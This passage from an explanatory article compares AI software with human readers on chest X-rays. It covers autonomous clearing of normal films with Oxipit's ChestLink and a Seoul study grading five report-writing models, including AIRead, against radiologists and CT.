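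The other study did include a human reader, who had no more information than the software. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) covered 920 patients from an emergency department in Mardin, Turkey, who had a standard frontal X-ray and then a CT within four hours. It tested hChestXR, a commercial product the hospital already used. An emergency physician with ten years' experience read the same films without the patients' histories, earlier images or the software's results. The reference standard was the signed CT report.

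Over eight findings, the software had a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 97.0%, compared with 62.0% and 92.5% for the physician. Its lead in sensitivity came mainly from pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures. For the other five findings, the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. The table shows who found each abnormality that was on the CT:

| Finding (number on CT) | Both | Software only | Physician only | Neither |
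|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (65) | 28 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Rib fracture (101) | 34 | 44 | 13 | 10 |
| Nodule or mass (98) | 18 | 44 | 14 | 22 |
| Pleural effusion (217) | 127 | 51 | 28 | 11 |
| Consolidation, or lung filled with fluid or infection (249) | 126 | 60 | 42 | 21 |
| Fluid in the lungs from congestion (100) | 33 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Partial lung collapse (153) | 47 | 42 | 38 | 26 |
| Lung opacity, any hazy or white area (249) | 141 | 48 | 49 | 11 |

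The software and the physician often missed different things. For partial collapse and hazy areas, the software found about as many cases missed by the physician as the physician found missed by the software. Damar and Yaman calculated that counting a finding whenever either reported it would raise sensitivity to 90.0% but produce 615 false alarms, compared with 181 for the software alone and 462 for the physician alone. Counting only the findings both reported would cut false alarms to 28 but miss more than half of the real findings. These calculations combine separate readings, and a physician who could see the software's marks might behave differently, as the young radiologists in Rome did.

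In this study the software raised fewer false alarms than the human reader, the reverse of the Danish result. It wrongly flagged a pneumothorax in 2 of 855 patients (0.2%), the same rate as the Danish radiologists, while the physician did so in 23 (2.7%). Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The human reader here was one emergency physician who had only the image, whereas the Danish study had 72 radiologists. The patients were younger, with an average age of 55, and nearly a third had come in with injuries. Damar and Yaman also excluded bedside films, on which the tools in Denmark and Ankara did worst. hChestXR may also be a better product than those of 2023.

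The selection of patients may also have raised the software's measured sensitivity. Doctors in the emergency department could see its results when they decided whom to send for CT, so a patient whose pneumothorax the software had flagged was more likely to get a CT and enter the study than one whose pneumothorax it had missed.

Neither team broke down its results by the number of findings on the film, so neither directly retested the steep fall in specificity that Plesner and colleagues measured. The Ankara results on bedside films give it some indirect support. The Mardin results show that a tool can raise few false alarms in younger patients with standard films, and that a physician without the patient's history can raise more than the tool does.

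### Looking for lung cancer on routine films

Detection is easier when a tool only has to look for one kind of finding. Oxipit's website quotes another study from *Radiology*, which tested how well software and 17 human readers detected lung nodules. The readers' average AUC was 0.81. Products from three of the vendors in the Danish comparison scored higher, with 0.90 for Annalise, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue. Some of the gap may arise because the software's scores are more finely graded than the readers', as in the Annalise reader study.

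The largest recent example of such a task is a search for unsuspected lung cancer at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) reported the results from a congress presentation by Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the Czech company Carebot. Between January 2025 and August 2026, software analysed 494,688 routine films, whatever the reason for the X-ray. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an outside panel re-examined those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up with CT or other tests, and doctors diagnosed 209 previously unknown cancers.

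That is one cancer for every 2,400 films or so, and about 20 follow-ups for each cancer, even though people had already removed many of the software's false alarms. For a disease as deadly as lung cancer, doctors may well accept that many follow-ups. They would be less willing to accept as many for each of the other findings on a long list. The search also reached people outside the age limits of the Czech screening programme. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75.

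The 209 cancers were found through the whole procedure, and the radiologists might have found some of them without the software. Nobody followed up all the films that the software marked as clear, so its sensitivity is unknown. Kvak also reported that 44.1% of patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer were at stages I to III, before the disease had spread widely, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. Because these are different kinds of patient, a fair test of whether the software leads to earlier diagnosis would compare the stage of new cancers at hospitals with and without it.

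## Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

False alarms matter much less when software only has to pick out normal X-rays, because they send a normal film to a radiologist who would have read it anyway. The serious mistake is reporting an abnormal film as normal, because nobody looks at it again. Developers of such software therefore accept a very high rate of false alarms to keep misses very rare.

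### From a score to a signed report

The software starts by scoring the film. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch test in which a commercial system scored every film from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. Software can turn such scores into a decision by taking the highest, so a film counts as normal only if every score is low. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks for 75 abnormalities and clears a film only if it finds none, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

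The threshold is chosen using films whose true status is known, so that nearly all the abnormal ones score above it. For 99.9% sensitivity on 1,231 abnormal films, it has to be low enough that only one of them scores below it. The software reports every film below the threshold as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist, including normal films that scored too high.

A threshold this strict is imprecise because it depends on the one or two abnormal films with the lowest scores. One miss in 1,231 is a rate of 0.08%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.45%. Oxipit begins each installation by running ChestLink on up to a couple of years of the hospital's past films to estimate how many it could clear there.

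The choice of threshold can greatly change how many abnormalities a tool misses. ChestLink uses the findings of ChestEye, the Oxipit product in the four-tool comparison. At its usual setting, ChestEye missed 20% of airspace disease and 32% of effusions. When ChestLink cleared only the films it rated normal with high confidence, it missed one of 617 critical films, which came from hospitals in the same region and the same month as those in the comparison.

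### ChestLink at four Danish hospitals

That result comes from Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They took consecutive back-to-front films of 1,529 adults from January 2020, and three chest radiologists sorted them into normal, abnormal but unremarkable, remarkable, and critical. Only 429 films (28%) were normal. The team then compared ChestLink with the original reports, leaving out 22 reports that said too little to classify:

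| Measure | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Sensitivity for critical films | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |
| Specificity | 28.0% (120 of 429) | 91.8% |

*Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the Diagnostic Imaging article that gives the reports' specificity, has a slightly misleading headline. ChestLink's sensitivity was 26.8 percentage points higher than that of the reports, or 37% higher in relative terms.

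Plesner and colleagues say that comparing ChestLink's accuracy with a radiologist's is not meaningful because the two work at "entirely different operating points". A radiologist has to balance misses against false alarms, while the developers tuned ChestLink only to avoid misses. A radiologist who called nearly every film abnormal could probably match the software's sensitivity but would not be useful. ChestLink called 1,399 of the 1,529 films abnormal. Of those, 78% were abnormal, hardly more than the 72% among all the films, so the flag would not have helped a radiologist find what the reports had missed.

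The reports' misses were also less alarming than their sensitivity of 72.3% suggests. Of the 299 abnormal films that the reports treated as normal, 190 had only inconsequential abnormalities, which these hospitals do not routinely mention. The researchers therefore think they underestimated the radiologists' sensitivity. Of the other 109, 39 were critical, but that category was broad and included 40% of all the patients. The one critical film that ChestLink missed showed a faint shadow from pneumonia.

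ChestLink cleared 130 films, which a hospital's radiologists would not have to read. Of these, 120 were normal, or 7.8% of all the films in the study. The other ten, or one in 13, had some abnormality. The share was this high despite a sensitivity above 99% because abnormal films were so common in these hospitals.

### How many films, at what risk

A year later the same group tested another commercial tool, which they had adapted to give each film a single probability of being "remarkable". *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used 1,961 films from four Danish hospitals, again from January 2020. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The unremarkable group included films with certain harmless findings agreed in advance. The tool's specificity was 24.5% at 99.9% sensitivity,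 47.1% at 99% and 52.7% at 98%.

For every 1,000 films like these, of which 628 are remarkable and 372 are not, the rounded results would be:

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Films left for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91 | Fewer than 1 | 908 |
| 99.0% | 175 | 6 | 818 |
| 98.0% | 196 | 13 | 791 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% clears about 15 more unremarkable films for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98% clears only three or four more per extra miss, which is a poor trade-off. The team chose these thresholds using the same films they tested them on, so they might perform somewhat worse on new films.

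Plesner told RSNA that the software could have reported more than 20% of all the films with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, so they missed findings on about 81 of every 1,000 films, while the software at its loosest setting would miss them on 13. But radiologists would still read the 791 films that the software did not report, and would presumably miss findings on them at the usual rate. Any of the software's 13 misses that a radiologist would have caught is an additional error, so the hospital would miss more than before unless a shorter queue made its radiologists more careful.

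The kind of miss matters too. To compare like with like, the team set the software to the same sensitivity as the reports, so that each missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable films, and a chest radiologist graded the misses:

| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

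Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. In HCPLive, Plesner again attributes this to clinical context, which only the radiologists took into account. A radiologist who leaves out an old scar may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter, whereas the software's misses depend only on how the film looks. Plesner concluded that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can safely report alone. In this study, the software's rate of critical misses fell to the radiologists' rate at a sensitivity of 95.4%, where it missed about 57 films in total instead of 158.

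The two Danish studies also show how much the results depend on the definition of normal. Radiologists' reports from the same month had a sensitivity of 72.3% in the first study and 87.2% in the second, probably in large part because the second did not penalise them for leaving out harmless findings. The software's specificity also falls when it flags such findings on films classed as normal. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated a similar tool, which flagged 112 of 458 normal films. The paper attributes this partly to old rib fractures and small, long-standing nodules that radiologists had seen no need to mention, and partly to nipple shadows.

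### Where most films are normal

The share of films that software can clear depends heavily on who the patients are. *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024) tested a tool on 14,057 outpatient films, 70.7% of which showed nothing that needed action. The tool identified 29.1% of those as normal, almost the same proportion as ChestLink in Denmark. Because a much larger share of the outpatient films were normal, this came to 20.6% of all films, compared with 7.8% in Denmark. The tool missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases and missed no critical findings.

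The table puts these two studies beside three from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. "Cleared" includes the films that the software cleared by mistake:

| Patients | Films | Abnormal | Cleared | Abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) |
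| Outpatients | 14,057 | 29% | 20.9% | About 45 of 4,100 (1.1%) |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) |

The Indian result shows why the share of films cleared is a poor way to judge such software. The software cleared nearly all the films but missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only one cleared film in 1,000 was abnormal, because disease was so rare. The rate was one in 1,250 for the visa applicants, far lower than the one in 13 in Denmark, even though the software missed a larger share of the applicants' abnormal films.

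The review's largest prospective study comes from Moscow, where software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening films as normal, including 290 that were abnormal. The review comes from the centre behind that programme. Its table lists no false alarms for the Moscow software, which would mean that all 260,000 or so films the software held back were abnormal. That is 45% of a screening population, while the review puts reported rates of disease at 1% to 20%. Most likely the researchers counted every film the software held back as abnormal, in which case the specificity of 100% is meaningless. The review declares the technology ready for clinical practice but rates the certainty of its evidence as low. Only two of its 11 studies were prospective.

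### What the rules allow and what hospitals do

In April 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink became the first product to receive European certification for reporting normal chest X-rays by itself. The certificate, a class IIb CE mark for medical devices, allows the product to be sold in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). According to Sectra's current product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off normal films "without a radiologist read" and puts all the others on the radiologists' worklist.

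Lunit's INSIGHT CXR4, which also has a CE mark, offers "autoreporting" for films it rates normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Lunit updates chest x-ray software, secures CE mark*. However, "autoreporting" can also mean drafting a report for a radiologist to sign. In breast screening, Vara gained European certification in September 2026 to report normal examinations without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

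The United States appears to have cleared no product for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In September 2026, the Food and Drug Administration cleared a new chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth for detection only, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Sectra said in March 2026 that it was still working towards approval for ChestLink outside Europe.

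Even in Europe, certification has not taken radiologists out of the process. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried ChestLink on about 20,000 films and found that the software could clear 15–20% of them at 99.9% sensitivity. According to Oxipit, the hospital has not let it report alone, because Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate each result before release. At 80 to 100 films a day and three to four minutes each, clearing that share would save a modest 36 to 80 minutes of a radiologist's day, and probably less, since normal films are quicker to read. The hospital is now studying whether clearing more films would justify slightly lower sensitivity.

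Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, began a pilot in June 2025 in which ChestLink writes preliminary normal reports for radiologists to check. Oxipit (2025) quotes the project's leader as saying that using ChestLink without radiologist review is a future goal.

ChestLink clears the largest share of films in occupational check-ups, where nearly everyone is healthy. At Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, it clears about 80% of these films as normal, and the examining doctor can act on the result immediately. Payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, according to Oxipit. All of these hospital figures come from Oxipit, the vendor, which chose the customers it wrote about.

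### Why the films that remain are harder

At 99% sensitivity, the second Danish tool would leave 818 of every 1,000 films for radiologists to read, and 622 of those would be remarkable. Radiologists would still do nearly all the work of describing disease. The software's success on the other films is little evidence that it could do that work, because ChestLink's task, as Sectra's product page sums it up, is to answer a single question: "does this chest X-ray need a radiologist?"

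Software can correctly judge whether a chest X-ray is normal and still be wrong about everything else on it. If it mistakes an old scar for pneumonia or puts an effusion on the wrong side, the film still goes to a radiologist, and the result counts as a success in the study.

Films with many findings are the easiest to recognise as abnormal. Suppose a tool misses each of the invented heart-failure patient's four findings one time in five, independently of the others. It will miss all four on only 0.16% of such films (0.2⁴), so it will send the other 99.8% to a radiologist. But it will detect all four on only 41% (0.8⁴). With eight findings, it will almost never miss them all, but it will detect them all on only 17% of films.

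ChestLink can also leave a film unreported, and in the Danish study it did this with more than nine films in ten. A report-writing model meant to take over a radiologist's list has to produce text for every film. When the Leiden hospital started working with Oxipit in 2018, it was evaluating full reports written by software. It switched to sorting normal films from abnormal ones because building the patient's clinical context into the software proved too difficult.

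## Five report-writing models in a Seoul emergency department

A report-writing model has to select which findings to report from each X-ray and how to describe them. Lim and colleagues ran five of these models on the same chest X-rays from an emergency department in Seoul, then had chest specialists grade the models' reports and the hospital radiologists' reports. The specialists graded one model's reports higher than the radiologists' and the other four models' reports lower.

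### How a model turns an image into text

The model has two main parts. An image encoder cuts the X-ray into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers that summarises its contents. The encoder that Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *TransXplainRRG*, chose uses squares four pixels wide and merges neighbouring squares in stages, so that the later numbers describe larger areas. A language model then writes the report one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the image and on the words it has already written. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

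P(report | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | image, word 1) × P(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

Training uses old X-rays and the reports radiologists wrote on them. For each word of a real report, the training program adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. The penalty is 0.1 for a word given a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 for a word given 0.01. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over many thousands or even millions of reports. *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model trained this way, after an earlier stage in which it learned to match images with text.

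The penalty measures how well the model predicts a radiologist's wording, which usually but not always requires getting the findings right. "Small left effusion" and "small right effusion" differ by one word, and getting the side wrong may add no more to the penalty than failing to predict an adjective. A model can also reduce its penalty a good deal by learning which phrases are common. Few patients have a pneumothorax, so "no pneumothorax" is a safe guess for almost any film.

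The finished text also doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose a faint shadow leads a model to put the probability of an effusion at 30%. A detection tool would show a score of 0.30, and a hospital worried about missed effusions could set its threshold below that. All five models in Seoul always picked the most likely next word, and a model that works this way would write "no effusion", just as it would if the probability were 1%.

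Training reports also contain information that isn't in the image. The radiologists who wrote them often had earlier films, a side view and the patient's history, so they might write that an effusion was unchanged. They might also note that they had phoned the treating doctor. A model trained on such reports can learn to write these sentences without any basis. Xiang and colleagues point out that most models work from the current examination alone and cannot directly assess change. Their own model, CPVB-RG, also uses the patient's most recent earlier film. On a large public collection, it still reported only 48% of the findings that software extracted from the original reports, and 45% of the findings it reported were not in those reports.

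Good style is therefore weak evidence of a good reading. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a test of Janus-Pro-CXR, a model for chest X-rays, on 300 films. Evaluators who judged only the language found its reports hard to tell from the originals. The reports' quality scores averaged 3.22, about twice the 1.57 of the general-purpose Janus-Pro, but varied a lot even though the reports looked equally professional (standard deviation 1.14).

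### Flamingo-CXR on the wards and in intensive care

In an earlier study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Tanno and colleagues asked certified radiologists to compare reports by the model Flamingo-CXR with reports by clinicians. According to *ChestX-Transcribe*, a paper on another report-writing model, the radiologists judged the AI report at least as good as the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from ordinary inpatients and outpatients, but in only 56.1% of intensive care cases.

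*Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, a review of medical AI models, describes Flamingo-CXR's reports as comparable in quality to those of human experts. That description is more accurate for the ordinary patients than for the intensive care patients. Intensive care films often show several findings and devices at once, and most are bedside films, on which the detection tools in Denmark and Ankara also did worse. The percentages also count ties as successes for the AI, and ties are likely on normal films, where both reports only have to say that nothing is wrong.

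### Grading six reports on every film

Lim and colleagues posted their study online in November 2025 and published it in *European Radiology* in June 2026. All 478 patients had their X-ray and CT on the same day, and about half of the films were front-to-back views. The five models differed widely in size and training:

| Model | Developer | Size (parameters) | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
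| AIRead | Soombit.ai, Korea | 2.6 billion | About 14 million chest X-rays with reports |
| MAIRA-2 | Microsoft Research | 6.9 billion | 510,000 chest X-rays with reports |
| MedVersa | Harvard University | 6.9 billion | 122,000 chest X-rays with reports, plus other medical images |
| Lingshu | Alibaba | 7 billion | 2.55 million medical examples, 13% of them X-rays |
| MedGemma | Google DeepMind | 4 billion | Several kinds of medical image; its chest X-ray reports came mainly from the collection MedVersa used |

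AIRead works partly like a detection tool. Lim and colleagues explain that its encoder locates areas that may be abnormal and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and its language model writes the report from that output. The team tested version 0.2.5, which was for research use only. Anyone can download the other four models for free.

MAIRA-2 was at a disadvantage because it received only a single frontal X-ray. Microsoft designed it to also use a side view, an earlier film and the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The prompts, which Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) list in a supplement, also differed in how much they asked for. Lingshu's asked for findings and an impression, while MedGemma's was only "Describe this X-ray". MedGemma might have written a more usable report if its prompt had asked for one. A larger version of MedGemma came out too late for the study.

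Three chest radiologists, one to four years past their specialist training, graded the reports. For each patient, they looked at the X-ray and all six reports in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one. They did not use the CT at this stage. With 478 X-rays and three graders, each source received 1,434 ratings. The percentages below are shares of those ratings. "Acceptable" means the grader would use the report as it stood or after minor edits, and "clear" means the grader rated its language good or excellent.

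| Source | Median length | Unacceptable, significant miss (3b) | Acceptable | Acceptable without edits | Hallucination | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 words | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 words | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 275 words | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 words | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
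| MedVersa | 46 words | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 words | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead's lead over the radiologists on misses and acceptability was statistically significant, but its reports still contained many errors. When the team also counted understandable misses that were likely to matter clinically (2b), AIRead's miss rate rose to 20.3% of ratings, compared with 30.3% for the radiologists.

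MedVersa and Lingshu scored highest for clarity but had the most unacceptable misses. MedGemma missed less but wrote less clearly, tending to list possibilities instead of choosing between them. RADPEER scoring penalizes this little, because a report that names nearly everything misses very little. In a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, part of the lung had plainly collapsed under the pressure of the air. MedGemma wrote that the collapsed part could be a mass, an infection, fluid or consolidation. Its rate of significant misses (2b or 3b) was 27.9%, about the same as the radiologists', but a doctor would have had to read 275 words to find out what was wrong.

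### Hallucinated comparisons and phone calls

The hallucination category covered comparisons with an earlier film, references to a side view, details of the patient's history, and measurements. The graders marked a hallucination in about a sixth of their ratings of MAIRA-2. In one case, the model compared the film with an earlier one it had not received. MedVersa's report on the young man with the pneumothorax mentioned communication with a physician.

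A model would pick up sentences like these from old reports. Report length doesn't explain the differences here, even though longer reports leave more room for such sentences. MedGemma wrote by far the longest reports and hallucinated the least of the four free models, while MAIRA-2 wrote the shortest and hallucinated the most. One likely reason for MAIRA-2's hallucinations is that it was trained on examples that included earlier films but was given none here.

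AIRead received only four hallucination ratings out of 1,425. Its language model works from a list of detected findings, which may make it less likely to invent context. It also learned largely from Korean reports, which tend to be very short, but Lim and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The single hallucination recorded in the radiologists' reports was a false positive that one grader had mislabeled.

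The definition of hallucination is narrow. A report that describes a nonexistent pneumothorax counts as a false positive instead, because a frontal film can show a pneumothorax. MedVersa made this mistake in its report on a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% therefore excludes such errors, and its other reports could still contain false statements.

### What the reports mentioned and what CT showed

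After the grading, the team checked the reports against CT. One of three chest radiologists reviewed each scan for 15 findings, and software extracted the findings that each report mentioned. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, for the four findings with the most bearing on the comparison:

| Source | Lung opacity (257 patients) | Pleural effusion (202) | Nodule or mass (112) | Enlarged heart (75) |
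|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 61%, 85% | 43%, 97% | 21%, 97% | 21%, 98% |
| AIRead | 78%, 71% | 68%, 92% | 37%, 87% | 87%, 78% |
| MedGemma | 77%, 48% | 72%, 75% | 27%, 83% | 73%, 81% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51%, 83% | 44%, 91% | 7%, 98% | 72%, 86% |
| MedVersa | 39%, 87% | 48%, 97% | 4%, 98% | 69%, 87% |
| Lingshu | 16%, 89% | 21%, 90% | 1%, 99% | 87%, 62% |

AIRead reported more of the real abnormalities than the radiologists did, but it also made more false statements. Across these four findings, it reported 444 of the 646 abnormalities seen on CT and made 222 false positive statements, while the radiologists reported 282 and made 58. AIRead's 162 additional correct findings came with 164 additional false ones. Of its positive statements, 67% were correct, compared with 83% of the radiologists'.

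The balance between extra detections and false alarms differed by finding. AIRead found 51 more effusions than the radiologists with 15 more false alarms, a clear improvement. For lung opacity, it found 44 more with 32 more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity for opacity was 74% for AIRead and 73% for the radiologists, so AIRead may simply have reported opacity more readily. For nodules, it found 18 more and raised 35 more false alarms.

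The sensitivity of a written report depends on what the radiologist chooses to mention as well as what they see. Radiologists are unlikely to have overlooked four in five enlarged hearts, which are among the easier things to see on a chest X-ray. They probably saw many of them but didn't think them worth mentioning in a five-word report, or attributed their size to the front-to-back view, which magnifies the heart. The extraction software counted every unmentioned finding as absent. The Danish radiologists' reports lost sensitivity in the same way when they left out harmless findings.

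The graders may also have penalized false alarms less than they would have with CT, because they had only the X-ray. On an X-ray, a magnified heart or a faint shadow can look like disease to a grader even when CT shows no disease. This could be one reason AIRead did so well on RADPEER despite having nearly four times as many false alarms on these four findings.

Lingshu and MedVersa seem to have defaulted to normal wording in uncertain cases. Their specificity for lung opacity and effusions was 87% or higher, but Lingshu missed more than three-quarters of both. It also missed all nine pneumothoraces, including the large one in the 26-year-old. But it reported 155 of 403 normal-sized hearts as enlarged, so a model's default can differ between findings.

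### Rare findings

For less common findings, the counts are more informative than the percentages:

| Finding (number on CT) | Radiologists | AIRead | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the heart (59) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mass in the centre of the chest (19) | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Cavity in the lung (15) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mass at the root of the lung (10) | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Miliary nodules (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
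| Pneumothorax (9) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Aortic aneurysm (7) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pneumoperitoneum (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIRead did best on masses in the centre of the chest, finding 11 of 19 with only four false alarms. It found eight of the ten masses at the root of the lung but raised 25 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings there were right. The radiologists did better on cavities.

None of the models reported miliary nodules in any of the ten patients who had them. These tiny spots scattered through both lungs can be a sign of tuberculosis that has spread through the blood. With only ten cases, the true sensitivity could still be as high as about 31%. None of the models reported the one case of pneumoperitoneum either, which is free air in the abdomen, often from a hole in the stomach or bowel, and can need urgent surgery.

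The radiologists missed all 11 of these cases too. Lim and colleagues note that chest X-rays have limited ability to show either condition. Very small nodules may not be visible, and free air is much harder to see if the patient was lying down. The CT comparison counted every case whether or not it was visible on the X-ray, so the zeros could reflect the limits of the models, the X-rays or both. Counting only the visible cases, as the Ankara team did, would have been a fairer test of the models.

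Fluid around the heart was far more common, and CT showed it in 59 patients. A small amount may not change the heart's outline on an X-ray, and a large amount can look like an enlarged heart. The 35-year-old with chest discomfort seemed to have an enlarged heart on X-ray, but CT showed that the cause was fluid around it. AIRead's description of an enlarged heart counted as correct under the graders' scheme, although his doctor would have needed the CT to find the cause.

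### How far AIRead's lead reaches

The radiologists' reports that AIRead outperformed were very short. Half had five words or fewer, which is too few to describe the invented heart-failure patient's effusion, heart, nodule and drain, or to say what had changed. Radiologists in Korea commonly write this briefly, and all three graders worked at the same hospital and were used to the style. AIRead's reports were also short, with a median of ten words, so the result might not hold in a country where radiologists write a full paragraph of findings and an impression.

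The word "radiologists" also needs some care. Until February 2024, mainly trainees had read the emergency films. Then most trainees went on strike, and certified radiologists took over the emergency work on top of their usual duties. Trainees had written the reports on 358 of the 478 films, or three-quarters, and certified radiologists had written the other 120. Lim and colleagues gave the rates of unacceptable, significant misses for each group:

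| Who wrote the hospital's report | Hospital's reports | AIRead on the same films |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees (358 films) | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Certified radiologists (120 films) | 15.8% | 4.4% |

AIRead also did better than certified radiologists, so inexperience cannot explain all of its advantage. Nor can the strike, since the trainees wrote their reports before it and still did worse than AIRead. But nobody compared AIRead with certified radiologists working under normal conditions, the comparison most hospitals would care about. Some radiologists may have finished their reports after the patient's CT was available, which could have helped them.

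The gap was much wider in older patients. AIRead's rate of unacceptable, significant misses was 4.8% in patients under 65 and 5.7% in those aged 65 and over, while the radiologists' rate rose from 9.3% to 17.7%. Older patients tend to have more findings on their films, so AIRead may be more accurate on complicated images, or very short reports may leave out more when there is more to report. The study did not sort its films by number of findings, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Even in older patients, the graders would have edited about half of AIRead's reports.

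Blind grading only works if the graders can't guess who or what wrote each report. Here a five-word report was easy to tell from a 275-word one, and one grader consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists. AIRead's short reports looked much more like the hospital's own. The graders also saw all six reports on a film together, so a finding in one could alert them that another had left it out. Grading the reports side by side keeps the standard consistent within each case, but it probably made omissions in the shortest reports more noticeable.

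Two of the five authors have a stake in the result. Saehoon Kim is Soombit.ai's chief technical officer, Hyungjin Kim is its medical director, and both own shares and helped design the study. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled the data, did the analysis, and was one of the three graders. AIRead was the only commercial model in the test, so its lead over the other four is weak evidence of how it would do against another company's product.

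The researchers excluded reports that mentioned an earlier film, which removed only 19 of the 500 patients with suitable symptoms, too few to have changed the result much. The team did not test radiologists working with the models. In a different study, radiologists who started from AIRead's drafts saved an average of 14 seconds per film, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

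### A similar model against better reports

The closest thing to a second test comes from the same hospital and company. In September 2025, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues, including Lim, published a study of KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), seven chest radiologists judged reports on X-rays of 1,539 people from intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public collection of outpatient films. The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded intensive care patients.

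AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the results, which the table sets beside AIRead's:

| Study | Acceptable: AI | Acceptable: radiologists | Without edits: AI | Without edits: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead, emergency patients | 84.5% | 74.3% | 58.2% | 43.5% |
| KARA-CXR, three settings | 88.4% | 89.2% | 66.8% | 75.7% |

KARA-CXR matched the radiologists on the looser criterion but scored lower on the stricter one. The two AI models had fairly similar scores, while the radiologists' reports scored far higher in the second study than in the first. The studies used different models, patients and graders, and check-up X-rays are easier to report than emergency ones. Still, AIRead seems to have come out ahead at least as much because the reports it was compared with were weak as because its own were good.

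The trade-off between misses and false alarms was similar in both studies. For abnormalities that needed follow-up, KARA-CXR had a sensitivity of 81.2%, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports, but its specificity was 81.0%, compared with 93.6%. Most of the radiologists in the study said KARA-CXR's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own. An editorial published with the study placed models at this level between trainees and certified radiologists.

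As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the AIRead comparison. The June 2026 article uses the same patients and ratings as the preprint. The closest independent evidence is the blind review of MAIRA-X, Microsoft's successor to MAIRA-2, in which the model's reports had more critical errors than the radiologists' reports.

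## Report-writing models on chest X-ray and CT, measured against a fixed normal report

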